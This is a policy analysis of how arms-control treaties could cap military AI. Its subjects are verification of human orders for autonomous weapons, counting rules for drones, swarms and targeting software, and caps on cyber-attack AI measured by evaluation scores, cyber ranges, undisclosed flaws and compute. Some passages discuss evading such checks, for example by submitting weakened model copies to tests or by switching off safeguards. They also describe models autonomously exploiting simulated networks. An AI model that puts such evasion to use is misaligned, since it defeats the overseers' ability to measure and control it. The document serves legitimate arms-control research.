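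4. International inspectors periodically collect the hashes, while the army keeps the recordings.
5. Months later, the inspectors ask for the recordings of selected attacks and check that they produce the same hashes.

The order must come before the shot, and the code in the weapon's glass box shows that the weapon was in contact with the control station that issued the order. Because the recording is hashed from the start, an army cannot edit it undetected after an attack becomes controversial. A spy would learn nothing useful from the hashes alone.

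Altmann would check recorded attacks chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. Signs would include a reaction too fast for a human, or a swarm that split into more groups than its operators could handle. Random checks could be quite effective. If 5% of an army's recorded attacks lacked a genuine human order, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

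That calculation assumes the recordings reveal the violation. An operator who approves every target within a second produces a valid recording, even if the machine made the real choice. Gubrud and Altmann would address this by requiring commanders to judge targets from raw data, without relying on the machine's assessment. The recording could show which data appeared on the screen, but not how carefully anyone looked at it.

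Weapons that destroy themselves in the attack pose another problem, because nobody can recover a glass box from the wreck. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station before impact, but this requires a working link when the enemy is most likely to be jamming it. He acknowledges that the rules for such weapons, and the scope for cheating in general, need more research.

The larger gap is that an army could use a weapon it never registered. The weapon would have no glass box and leave no hash, so inspectors would need witnesses, wreckage or intercepted signals to learn of its use. The glass boxes would also record nothing in peacetime, when an army could store thousands of drones with autonomous software ready to load.

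## What could a cap on autonomous targeting weapons measure?

An autonomous weapon system is usually described as a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. States have discussed such weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a definition. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that India, Japan and Singapore want a weapon to count only if it performs all three functions, and fear that dropping "identify" would make the definition cover ordinary guided missiles. Most other states, including Britain and Switzerland, would drop the word because they think selecting a target already includes identifying it.

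Some weapons already in use come close to meeting both definitions. The Bumblebee, an AI-powered drone operating in Ukraine, attacks on its own once a person has chosen the target, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* (2026). Neither definition covers it, because it does not select its targets. But a drone that can recognise and follow a chosen vehicle already has much of the equipment it would need to choose one.

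A cap could apply to individual weapons that select and strike targets, to swarms (groups of drones that share information and act together), or to software that proposes targets to people.

### Measures for a single weapon

Inspectors can count aircraft, but they cannot see whether a person or software chooses the targets. As an article in Communications of the ACM points out, lethal autonomy is a set of features that engineers can add to most weapons, not a type of weapon.

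| Measure | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of airframes | Large stocks of drones | Better software in the same drones |
| Number of launchers | Drones fired from tubes or trucks | Quadcopters that take off from the ground |
| Annual production | Large factories | Small workshops and converted hobby drones |
| Range | Drones that fly deep into a rival's territory | Short-range drones that a larger aircraft releases near the target |
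| Minimum weight, size or payload | Small drones for killing people | Large autonomous aircraft, tanks and submarines |
| Permitted target types | Weapons set to hunt people | A weapon whose owner changes the setting |
| Time or area of operation | Weapons that roam widely or wait for long periods | A weapon whose owner removes the limit before launch |

A range limit would be the most relevant to nuclear stability, but it would have to include the range of any aircraft or missile that carries the weapon. Altmann and Suter (2023), in *Small and Very Small Armed Aircraft and Missiles*, warn that large aircraft or missiles could bring swarms of small drones close to nuclear installations. A drone with a range of ten kilometres, carried this way, could threaten a base thousands of kilometres from its owner's border.

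A time limit would have to start when someone activates the weapon, because a limit on flying time would not count the time a drone spends waiting after it lands. Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, notes that a small attack drone can usually fly for only about 15 minutes. But he also describes drones that could land inside a building, switch on a low-power sensor every few seconds and wait days or weeks for a victim.

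Limits on target types have more support from existing practice. Israel's Harpy, for example, attacks only radars. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* suggests a treaty could exempt automatic defences that protect people by firing only at incoming munitions. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposes a ban on weapons that choose human targets from data such as weight, heat or sound. These rules are clear, but a list of permitted targets exists only in software, so inspectors would have little physical evidence of a breach until the weapon struck something.

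Production may be easier to watch than stockpiles. The AI researcher Stuart Russell told Breaking Defense, a military news site, that nobody could find everyone who makes a few drones. He thinks inspectors like those who enforce the chemical weapons ban could detect secret mass production. He was arguing for a complete ban, which would make any such factory illegal. A cap would let legal factories keep running, so inspectors would have to measure their output, which is harder.

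### Minimum sizes and payloads

The most specific published proposals set a minimum size for weapons instead of a maximum number, which is meant to exclude very small drones that could kill people in great numbers. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Russell, 2022) estimates that a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill someone at close range with three grams of explosive. A shipping container could hold a million of them, and an attacker could launch them all at once because they would need no operators.

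In late 2019 Russell joined a small meeting in Boston between supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. They discussed a compromise that would require such weapons to have a minimum weight and explosive payload. Under it, the great powers could keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. There was a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams and which armies still broadly observe.

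Russell suggested some tentative numbers in a 2021 podcast for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. He said the minimum payload might be 5 or 20 kilograms, "or whatever it might be". The choice matters a good deal:

| Weapon | Explosive payload | Legal with a 400 g minimum? | With a 5 kg minimum? | With a 20 kg minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's imagined quadcopter | 3 g | No | No | No |
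| Typical small attack drone in Ukraine, if autonomous | About 1 kg | Yes | No | No |
| Kargu-2 (Turkey) | About 1.4 kg | Yes | No | No |
| Harpy 2 (Israel) | About 23 kg | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rule would also have to specify whether it applied to the load a drone carries or the load it can lift. If it applied to lifting capacity, an army could comply by sending a large drone with a tiny charge. The rule would still make mass killing harder, because larger drones cost more and fewer fit in a container.

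Altmann and Suter propose minimum dimensions, which inspectors could check with a tape measure. The limits would apply to all armed aircraft and missiles, including remotely controlled ones, so nobody would need to examine the software. Altmann and Suter offer three versions, each less strict than the last, and compare the first two with databases they compiled in 2021.

| Minimum wingspan, length or rotor diameter | Minimum missile diameter | Existing types affected |
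|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 69 mm | 24 armed aircraft types, 19 of them deployed or on sale, and 45 missile types |
| 0.2 m | 40 mm | No armed aircraft and 8 missile types |
| 0.1 m | 20 mm | Mainly future weapons, such as insect-sized drones and pencil-sized missiles |

The two-metre rule would have the largest effect, but the war in Ukraine has made its adoption very hard to imagine. It would outlaw ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, and Choussat attributes 80% of the war's casualties to drone strikes. Armies would accept the 0.2-metre rule much more easily because they would give up almost nothing, but it would leave every FPV drone legal.

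Russell thinks a minimum weapon size would be better than nothing but far from ideal. States would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill, manufacturers would press for smaller weapons, and a black market would probably appear. He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple.

The proposal is also weak as a complement to a general ban because it would not limit the large systems that great powers fear from each other. It would protect civilians from massacre and make small autonomous weapons harder for terrorists to get. In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, Robert Trager responds to Russell by suggesting non-proliferation instead of a ban, since major powers do not give up important weapons for which they have no substitute. His approach has the same weakness, because it aims to stop the technology from spreading, not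 to limit the states that lead in it.

### One army, several totals

Suppose a treaty allows each state 10,000 "autonomous-capable" drones, and an imaginary army owns 50,000 armed drones of three types:

- 40,000 FPV drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target;
- 8,000 FPV drones with a module that takes over once the pilot has chosen a target;
- 2,000 loitering munitions, which circle over an area, choose a target and destroy themselves in the attack.

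The army also has 12,000 spare modules in a warehouse, each loaded with software and ready to fit to a plain FPV drone. It fires the loitering munitions from 100 trucks with 20 tubes each. The other drones take off from the ground. One program runs on all the modules and another on the loitering munitions.

| Counting rule | Total | Within a limit of 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Airframes that choose their own targets | 2,000 | Yes |
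| Airframes with any self-guidance | 10,000 | Yes, exactly |
| The same, plus one airframe for each spare module | 22,000 | No |
| All armed airframes | 50,000 | No |
| Launch trucks | 100 | Yes |
| Launch tubes | 2,000 | Yes |
| Different control programs | 2 | Yes |
| Copies of those programs, including spares | 22,000 | No |

Depending on what the cap counts, the same army could be far below the limit or five times over it. The narrowest count is also the easiest to evade. If a software update let the 8,000 guided FPV drones choose their own targets, that count would rise from 2,000 to 10,000 without any change an inspector could see.

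Counting spare modules would help, but Choussat puts the price of one at about $500, so the army could equip its remaining 28,000 plain drones for about $14 million. The modules are also small enough to fit in a drawer, so a state would have little reason to declare them.

Counting launchers is more useful for large weapons that cannot take off without them. The SALT treaties counted missile launchers because satellites could see silos but not missiles stored in warehouses. A limit on launch trucks would restrict how many loitering munitions an army could fire at once, but not how many it could store. It would not restrict FPV drones, which can take off without a launcher.

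A cap on the number of targeting programs would make little sense, because one program can run on a million drones. Capping the number of copies would come closer to limiting how many drones can use the software, but inspectors would have to search every computer that might hold a copy.

The most dependable cap would count every armed airframe, as the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe counted every tank in service within its area. Altmann and Suter include such a limit, modelled on that treaty, as the weakest of their five recommendations. They would prefer, in order, a ban on autonomous attack, a ban on autonomous swarms, limits on swarms, and minimum sizes. They leave the ceilings to later research.

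Even the word "airframe" could cause disputes. Under the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, Russia argued that American combat drones resembled cruise missiles closely enough to be illegal. The United States replied that drones were "two-way, reusable systems", according to the CNTR Monitor, a German arms control publication. By that test, a loitering munition would be a missile but a reusable bomber drone would not, so a new treaty would have to list both by name.

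### Millions of drones a year

The limit of 10,000 in this example is far below actual drone production. The US Army Secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told Reuters in November 2025 that Ukraine and Russia were each making about four million drones a year and that China could probably make more than twice as many. The US Army was buying about 50,000 a year and planned to buy at least a million over the next two to three years. These figures include piloted drones and do not show how many could guide themselves.

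A country that makes four million drones a year makes about 11,000 a day, so it would exceed the limit in less than a day if it stored them all. But armies at war use drones up quickly, and Choussat reports that 75% of some types never reach their targets. A country could therefore make millions and still have few in stock when it declared its holdings. In this respect small drones are more like artillery shells than tanks, and the European treaty did not limit ammunition. A cap on small drones would need to limit yearly production as well as stocks, and probably could not begin until the war in Ukraine had ended.

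The deployment of AI-enabled weapons is harder to measure than their production. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists publicly documented systems from 2019 to 2024. By 2024, Russia had deployed the Lancet loitering munition and Ukraine the Saker Scout quadcopter. The United States had deployed uncrewed ships under its Ghost Fleet programme but was still developing the Valkyrie, an autonomous aircraft meant to accompany piloted fighters. China had demonstrated an uncrewed patrol ship and the Jetank, which carries a swarm of smaller drones.

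Transformer cites an estimate that worldwide spending on autonomous weapons was almost $18 billion in 2025, and reports that the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize contest in early 2026 for swarms controlled by spoken commands. It also notes that people are still involved at some point in every attack by current weapons, sometimes because of hardware limits and sometimes only because of a choice in the software. A count of fully autonomous weapons might therefore be near zero today and very large after a software update.

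### Swarms

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn defines a swarm as several drones that collaborate to achieve shared objectives. Many drones flying together are therefore not necessarily a swarm. The chip company Intel flew light shows with 100 drones in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018, but one computer can run such a show from a script, with no drone reacting to another. An observer could count the drones but could not tell whether they were sharing information.

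A treaty could limit how many armed drones may operate together. If the limit were 100, an army could send ten groups of 100 and call them separate swarms, even if they exchanged data through a link that outsiders could not detect. To prevent this, the treaty could count all armed drones within a certain distance and time of each other as one swarm, as the rule that added together nearby nuclear explosions did. But in a crowded battle, this might group together drones from unrelated units.

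The number of weapons is also a poor guide to danger. In the podcast with Russell, Kallenborn described modelling by students at the US Naval Postgraduate School in which eight drones attacked an American destroyer and about four typically got through. A limit of 100 would allow twelve attacks of that size.

Kallenborn has proposed classifying armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction, possibly with thresholds for the number of drones and for the type and size of their munitions. Altmann and Suter develop this into a "swarm score". A large drone with a missile would count for more than a small one with a grenade, and the score could also include range and the means of carrying the swarm to its target. They do not suggest how to weight these factors, and negotiators could argue about that for years. The score would be easier to calculate for an army's declared equipment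 than for a swarm in flight.

A ban on autonomous attack would limit swarms more simply. Altmann and Suter argue that a swarm's effectiveness depends largely on its drones acting on their own, because one person cannot control hundreds of them. If every strike required a human order, a large swarm would need many operators and working radio links, which an enemy could jam.

### Can anyone cap Maven?

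Some of the most important military AI helps find targets but doesn't fire weapons. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017, at first with Google, to find and classify possible targets in large amounts of surveillance data. The software company Palantir later took over the project. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) reports that NATO now uses a version called the Maven Smart System. It also describes two Israeli programs, Lavender and Gospel, that use satellite images, intercepted messages and drone footage for targeting.

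These programs fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon because a person decides whether to attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would still regulate them. Their test covers any system that depends on machine learning with specific risks, such as misidentifying targets, if that machine learning contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force. This includes both drones and targeting software, with or without human supervision. They propose the test as a trigger for closer oversight, not as a way to limit how many systems an army has.

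A numerical cap on Maven would have four obvious units, none of them very good:

- **Installations:** one system can serve a whole alliance, so the number says little about its power.
- **Users:** an army could share an account or pass results on by telephone.
- **Targets proposed per day:** this is closest to what a rival fears, but the number appears only in the owner's records, and the owner could relabel a "target" as an "object of interest".
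- **Strikes on proposed targets:** outsiders can see some strikes, but not whether software suggested them.

The same software can also support supply planning, rescue and defence against surprise attack, so armies would resist a cap on the computers that run it or the people who use it. A limit on what it is used for would be more realistic. For example, two nuclear powers could agree not to use such systems to track each other's missile submarines, but neither could easily check what the other's analysts were searching for.

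Even after a strike, outsiders may not be able to tell what the software did. Reports have linked Maven to the strike at Minab, in southern Iran, in February 2026. Knowing that an army used Maven during a campaign would not establish that the software proposed a particular target, that its data were wrong or that nobody checked its suggestion. Investigators would need the system's records and the orders that followed. Anyone verifying a treaty that limited targeting software would need the same evidence, which armies guard closely.

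No physical boundary separates targeting software from weapons either. OpenAI has argued that its models cannot direct autonomous weapons for the Pentagon because they run only in data centres, not on drones. Anthropic reportedly rejected this reasoning because battlefield networks can connect data centres to drones. Transformer reports that drones of the kind used in Ukraine often recognise targets with a small model on a cheap onboard computer, while a data centre does the rest of the computing. A cap on only drones or only large models would therefore miss part of the system.

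### Rules on human control

Many advocates of regulation would avoid these counting problems by regulating how people control force. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2020), Frank Sauer argued for a legally binding duty to retain meaningful human control, because he thinks the strategic and ethical risks of unrestricted autonomy outweigh its military benefits. Human Rights Watch proposes a similar duty and prefers to regulate conduct rather than specific systems, so that drafters don't have to foresee every new technology. One rule could then cover a drone, a swarm and a program like Maven.

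Bruun and colleagues report that most states in the UN talks endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" in 2025. States disagree, however, about what it requires. Austria and Pakistan hold that existing law demands such control, while the United States regards it as useful guidance. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not prohibit autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons.

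A rule requiring human control would do little on its own to reassure a rival, though, because it does not limit how many weapons a country can have. A neighbour facing five million drones would have to trust their owner not to remove human control once a war began.

Negotiators could set a minimum time for human review of each target, which would make the rule partly numerical. Nobody appears to have proposed this for a treaty. If each target required five minutes of one operator's attention, 1,000 operators could approve at most 12,000 targets an hour and would need about 83 hours to approve a million. The rule would limit the speed of an attack without requiring anyone to count drones. The recordings that Gubrud and Altmann want armies to keep could show whether operators spent the full five minutes on each target.

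## What could a cap on AI for cyber-attack measure?

An AI system for cyber-attack is software running on ordinary chips, so inspectors can't count it as they can count drones. It searches other programs for flaws and writes exploits, which are code that takes advantage of those flaws. A treaty could limit such systems by their scores on agreed tests or by the length of attack they can carry out in a simulated network. It could also limit how many undisclosed flaws a state holds, or how much computing power it gives to offensive work. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, already measures test scores and attack length, but for safety rather than arms control.

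### Scores on agreed tests

AISI tests models on self-contained tasks that involve finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It uses a model's success rates to calculate a time horizon, the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

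A treaty could, for example, forbid any model with a horizon above four hours. The rule would be easy to understand, but the test has few hard tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can't measure how far its ability extends beyond them.

ExploitBench, another test, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100%. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions that public tests become unreliable when their answers leak into training data. OpenAI also tested Astra on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, where it scored 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra would therefore break a 50% cap on the original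 version but comply with it on the rebuilt one. Negotiators would have to keep replacing the questions, and each replacement would change what the cap meant.

The choice of test also affects how far apart two models appear. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that Astra succeeded in 100% of the simulated network attacks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 94%. On AISI's hardest simulated network, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none.

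Governments can at least share a test. In July 2026, British and American officials jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, partly with ExploitBench, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But the two countries are allies, and Kimi K3 is not a secret weapon. Under a treaty, an army would have to submit its own attack software to a test that a rival had helped write.

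### The length of a simulated attack

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must work through on its own. The model has to plan, link many steps and recover from failures, so ranges resemble real operations more closely than short tasks do.

| Range | What it simulates | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
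| Cooling Tower | A 7-step attack on an industrial control system | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | An attack on a better defended company network | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

The newest results, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), date from 1 December 2026. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges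 before.

A treaty could forbid any system that completes more than 16 of the 32 steps in the cyber range The Last Ones. But steps are poor units, because one may be trivial and the next too hard for most models. If a range has no built-in attack route, nobody knows in advance how many steps an attack needs, so the cap would have to use the success rate, the time or the cost.

The owners of the AI systems also must not see the test range in advance, or they could train on it. Each side could build a secret range and run the other's system on it, but both sides would then have to let a rival operate their attack software.

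### Why a score is only a lower bound

AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). A success proves that a model can do the task under the test's conditions, but a model may fail only because the testers did not draw out its full ability.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It finds that each tenfold increase in the computation a model uses during an attack improves performance by about the same amount, with no level at which the gains stopped. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per task so that it can compare models over time. It allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, and thinks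 performance would probably improve beyond that.

Better supporting software or a later version of the same model can also raise a score. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested did not complete Cooling Tower, but a newer one did. An owner who wanted to cheat could submit a weakened copy, as with the target recognisers discussed earlier.

Test results also depend on chance, so a model that fails 12 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. A system that succeeded only 5% of the time would have about a 95% chance of at least one success in 60 independent attempts. At $168 each, those attempts would cost about $10,000, though real defenders might notice the failures.

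A cap is meant to assure a rival that a system can do no more than the agreed amount, so the measurement must give an upper bound on the system's abilities. Most errors in measuring an AI system make it look weaker than it is, whereas errors in measuring nuclear explosions could make a yield look too high or too low.

Tests can also overstate the danger to real networks. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. The results are a lower bound on what the models can do in that simulation, but they don't measure how often a defended organisation would stop the models.

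### Counting undisclosed flaws

Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep some software flaws secret so that they can exploit them, which puts everyone who uses the software at risk, including the state. EternalBlue, an exploit that leaked from the US National Security Agency, helped the WannaCry attack spread to computers around the world in 2017.

An inventory cap on such flaws would be hard to check. A tank is still useful after an inspection, but a state that describes a secret flaw to a rival will probably lose the use of it, because the rival can then protect its own systems. One flaw in a popular operating system may also be more useful than a hundred in obscure programs, so the total would be a poor measure of a state's ability to attack.

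Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023), in *ExTRUST*, suggest a way for states to reduce their stocks without showing them to each other. They reason that a flaw known to two states is less valuable to both, since either could disclose it or defend against it. If each learned that another state held the same flaw, both would have more reason to report it to the software's maker. The system would work as follows:

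1. Each state describes every flaw it enters in a standard form, giving the affected product, the type of weakness and the faulty function in the code.
2. It turns each description into a short code, or hash.
3. It adds random dummy entries until its list is as long as everyone else's, which hides the size of its stock.
4. It attaches two secret random keys to each entry, one meaning "match" and the other "no match".
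5. The states' computers jointly compare the lists by multi-party computation, a method that produces an agreed result without revealing anyone's inputs.
6. The computation publishes one key for each entry. Only the state that made the entry knows what its key means.

A state thus learns which of the flaws it holds are also held by at least one other participant, but not which participant. It can then decide whether to report those flaws.

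The joint computation matters because hashes alone would not protect the secrets. In an earlier prototype, every state kept a copy of all the hashes. A state could write plausible descriptions of flaws, hash them and secretly check them against its copy. In the final design, no state has the others' hashes.

The comparison would be fast enough for arms control. Reinhold and colleagues estimate that it would take 2 minutes for two states with 100 flaws each, 31 minutes for five states with 500 each, and just over eight hours for 15 states with 1,000 each.

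Describing the flaws is harder. Two analysts may describe the same flaw differently, and the system then misses the match. If the descriptions are too vague, two different flaws may appear to match, and a state might give up a secret that nobody else had. Reinhold and colleagues consider missed matches tolerable but think states would quickly stop supporting the system if it produced false ones.

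ExTRUST does not set a cap, and its dummy entries hide how many flaws a state holds, which is the number an inventory cap would limit. States could also leave out their best flaws or keep matching ones secret. Suppose two states hold 500 flaws each, with 50 in common. If both disclose the shared flaws, each still has 450 that the other does not know about, and those are the most useful for a surprise attack.

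AI could make the method more productive, because states that search the same programs with similar models may find many of the same flaws. But the models could also quickly find new flaws to replace the disclosed ones. Reinhold and colleagues want states to try the system, and note that practical measures between states in this field have so far built confidence without limiting weapons.

### Computing power for offensive work

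An input cap could limit the computing power that a state uses to search for flaws and run attacks. At current prices, the cap would have to be extremely low to have much effect. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 successful runs against a network like Zero Energy. Performance rises only with the logarithm of computation, so even a tenfold cut in computing power would lower performance by a fixed amount rather than by nine-tenths.

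It is also unclear which computation would count as offensive, because a search for flaws in a common operating system looks the same whether the state means to repair or exploit them. Even if inspectors monitored every chip, they would learn how much computation the chips did but not what the owner would do with the results.

### The same skill finds and repairs flaws

The surge in AI-found flaws in 2026 shows how closely attack and defence overlap. Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws for software makers to fix, and an attacker with the same model could find such flaws too.

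When AISI used AI models to look for weaknesses in its own systems, one model found a flaw that would have let an ordinary user access other people's data, for less than £150 in tokens. Exploiting the flaw took five steps, and AISI compares the skills involved to those its cyber ranges test. A cap on performance in those ranges could therefore have banned the model that found the flaw.

Even a repair can help an attacker, since it shows where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studied repairs to the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned these repairs into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

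Some skills, such as avoiding detection, are more useful to attackers than to defenders. Irregular's results suggest that this skill can develop separately from others. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, while success at evasion rose only from 51% to 52%. A narrower cap might limit evasion alone, but defenders also imitate intruders to test their alarms, so they would still need an exemption.

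### Can cyber skill be separated from general ability?

The strongest cyber tools of 2026 are general models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It also leads in operating computers and browsers. Cyber skill has improved at about the same pace as programming in general. AISI's doubling time for cyber skill is 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months implied by software-engineering results from METR, a research non-profit.

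A generality limit would block successors to these models, so it would have more effect in cyberspace than in targeting. It would not require a definition of an attack tool. The methods used to check the main ban would also check this limit, and armed forces would not have to reveal their exploits.

A cap on AI for cyber-attack would not remove the capability that already exists. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of about half a year earlier on an index of cyber ability. AISI had estimated in July that downloadable models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten. The MIRI draft would leave such models in use.

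Narrow systems might also fill part of the gap. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest in which seven automated systems found, exploited and repaired software flaws without human help, long before today's general models. But they worked on a simplified operating system built for the contest, and Zero Energy seems to demand much broader skills. Developers have mostly improved general models, so there is little evidence on how far a purpose-built system could go if a treaty made it the only legal option.

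### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

States have already tried to regulate tools for cyber-attack, and the wording of the rules caused trouble for years. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, coordinates export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 it added controls related to "intrusion software", partly because companies were selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

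The definition of intrusion software covered software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a device's protections, if it also extracted or altered data or made a program run instructions supplied from outside. The controls applied to products specially designed to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and to technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself. The exclusion was meant to spare people whose computers merely contained malicious code.

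Security researchers objected that they develop and share much the same technology when they demonstrate a flaw. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules in May 2015, researchers feared they would need an export licence to send details of a flaw to a foreign colleague or to the company that had to repair it. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty. The United States dropped the draft rules and asked the group to revise the text.

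In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The United States issued its own rule in 2021, with a licence exception for many security exports. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

The Wassenaar exemptions depend on why someone shares the technology, because its technical features could not distinguish people who should be exempt from those who should not. A cap on AI for cyber-attack would meet the same problem on a larger scale. The Wassenaar controls also restrict only exports, so they do not limit what a member's own forces build, and China is not a member.

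AI companies face a similar problem with their safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models were refusing many requests from defenders. OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI too had to distinguish users by who they were, because defenders' requests looked like attackers' requests.

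### Are use limits the only feasible kind?

There is a strong case for regulating only what states do with cyber weapons. Every measure of the weapons themselves is easy to evade or hard to separate from defence, whereas a failed power grid or a disabled hospital is easy to see. A state can also obey a limit on use without revealing its tools. In 2015 a UN group of experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, recommended that states not deliberately damage critical infrastructure through cyber operations. The "No First Use" pledge in MIRI's hypothetical scenario would set a similar rule for AI.

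But such a rule offers little protection against a surprise attack. Victims may take months to identify an attacker, and an intruder who is spying can later use the same access for sabotage. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had kept access to some critical infrastructure for at least five years. They would not have broken a ban on damaging infrastructure until they caused harm. A government that fears for its nuclear command network would want a limit that applies earlier.

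Technical safeguards cannot close this gap between states. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI switched the safeguards off for its tests, and a government with its own model could do the same.

Use limits therefore seem the most feasible rules specific to cyberspace, but a generality limit would do more to restrain future capability. Tests could still help by triggering duties instead of setting a cap. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold already works roughly this way within one company. A model reaches it if it can produce working exploits, without human intervention, for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states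 that GPT-6 Astra meets the threshold, and the company strengthened its protections before releasing the model.

A treaty could require that once a model passes an agreed test of cyber-attack ability, states protect it from theft and give software makers early access to it. The test only needs to establish a lower bound on the model's ability, and one clear success does that. The rule would work better for commercial models, which outsiders can test, than for secret military ones, whose owners could avoid the test.

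## Could computing and data limits be set separately for military AI?

A cap on computing power or training data would spare inspectors from testing finished weapons or counting copies of their software. The proposed treaties set training thresholds for all AI, but a treaty could also set a lower threshold for military systems alone. Nobody appears to have drafted such a rule, though the United States briefly had something similar for biology.

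### The biological threshold of 2023

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about their most powerful AI models, including how they protected the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. The reporting threshold was 10^26 FLOP of training for most models, but 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as the order of units in DNA or proteins. The order did not limit how large a model companies could train.

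The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) does not explain the two figures, but its section on weapons of mass destruction focuses on biological weapons. Biology models also need much less computation than chatbots, so none of them would have reached the general threshold. The order set no lower figure for cyber-attacks. It told the Commerce Department to work out which models could help foreign hackers, and used 10^26 in the meantime.

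*Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, highlights one biology model above the threshold. The model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, is a protein model that took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Its developers in China finished training it four months before Biden signed the order. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

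Larger American models soon followed. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, took about 10^24 FLOP to train in 2024. Evo 2, which models DNA, took about twice as much, according to Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*. Its developers released it in February 2025, a month after President Donald Trump revoked the order.

No later law seems to have revived a separate threshold for biology. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model is normally one that can generate language, images or video, so a model that only produces protein sequences may fall outside the rules however large it is. California's 2025 law on frontier models and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP for all kinds of models.

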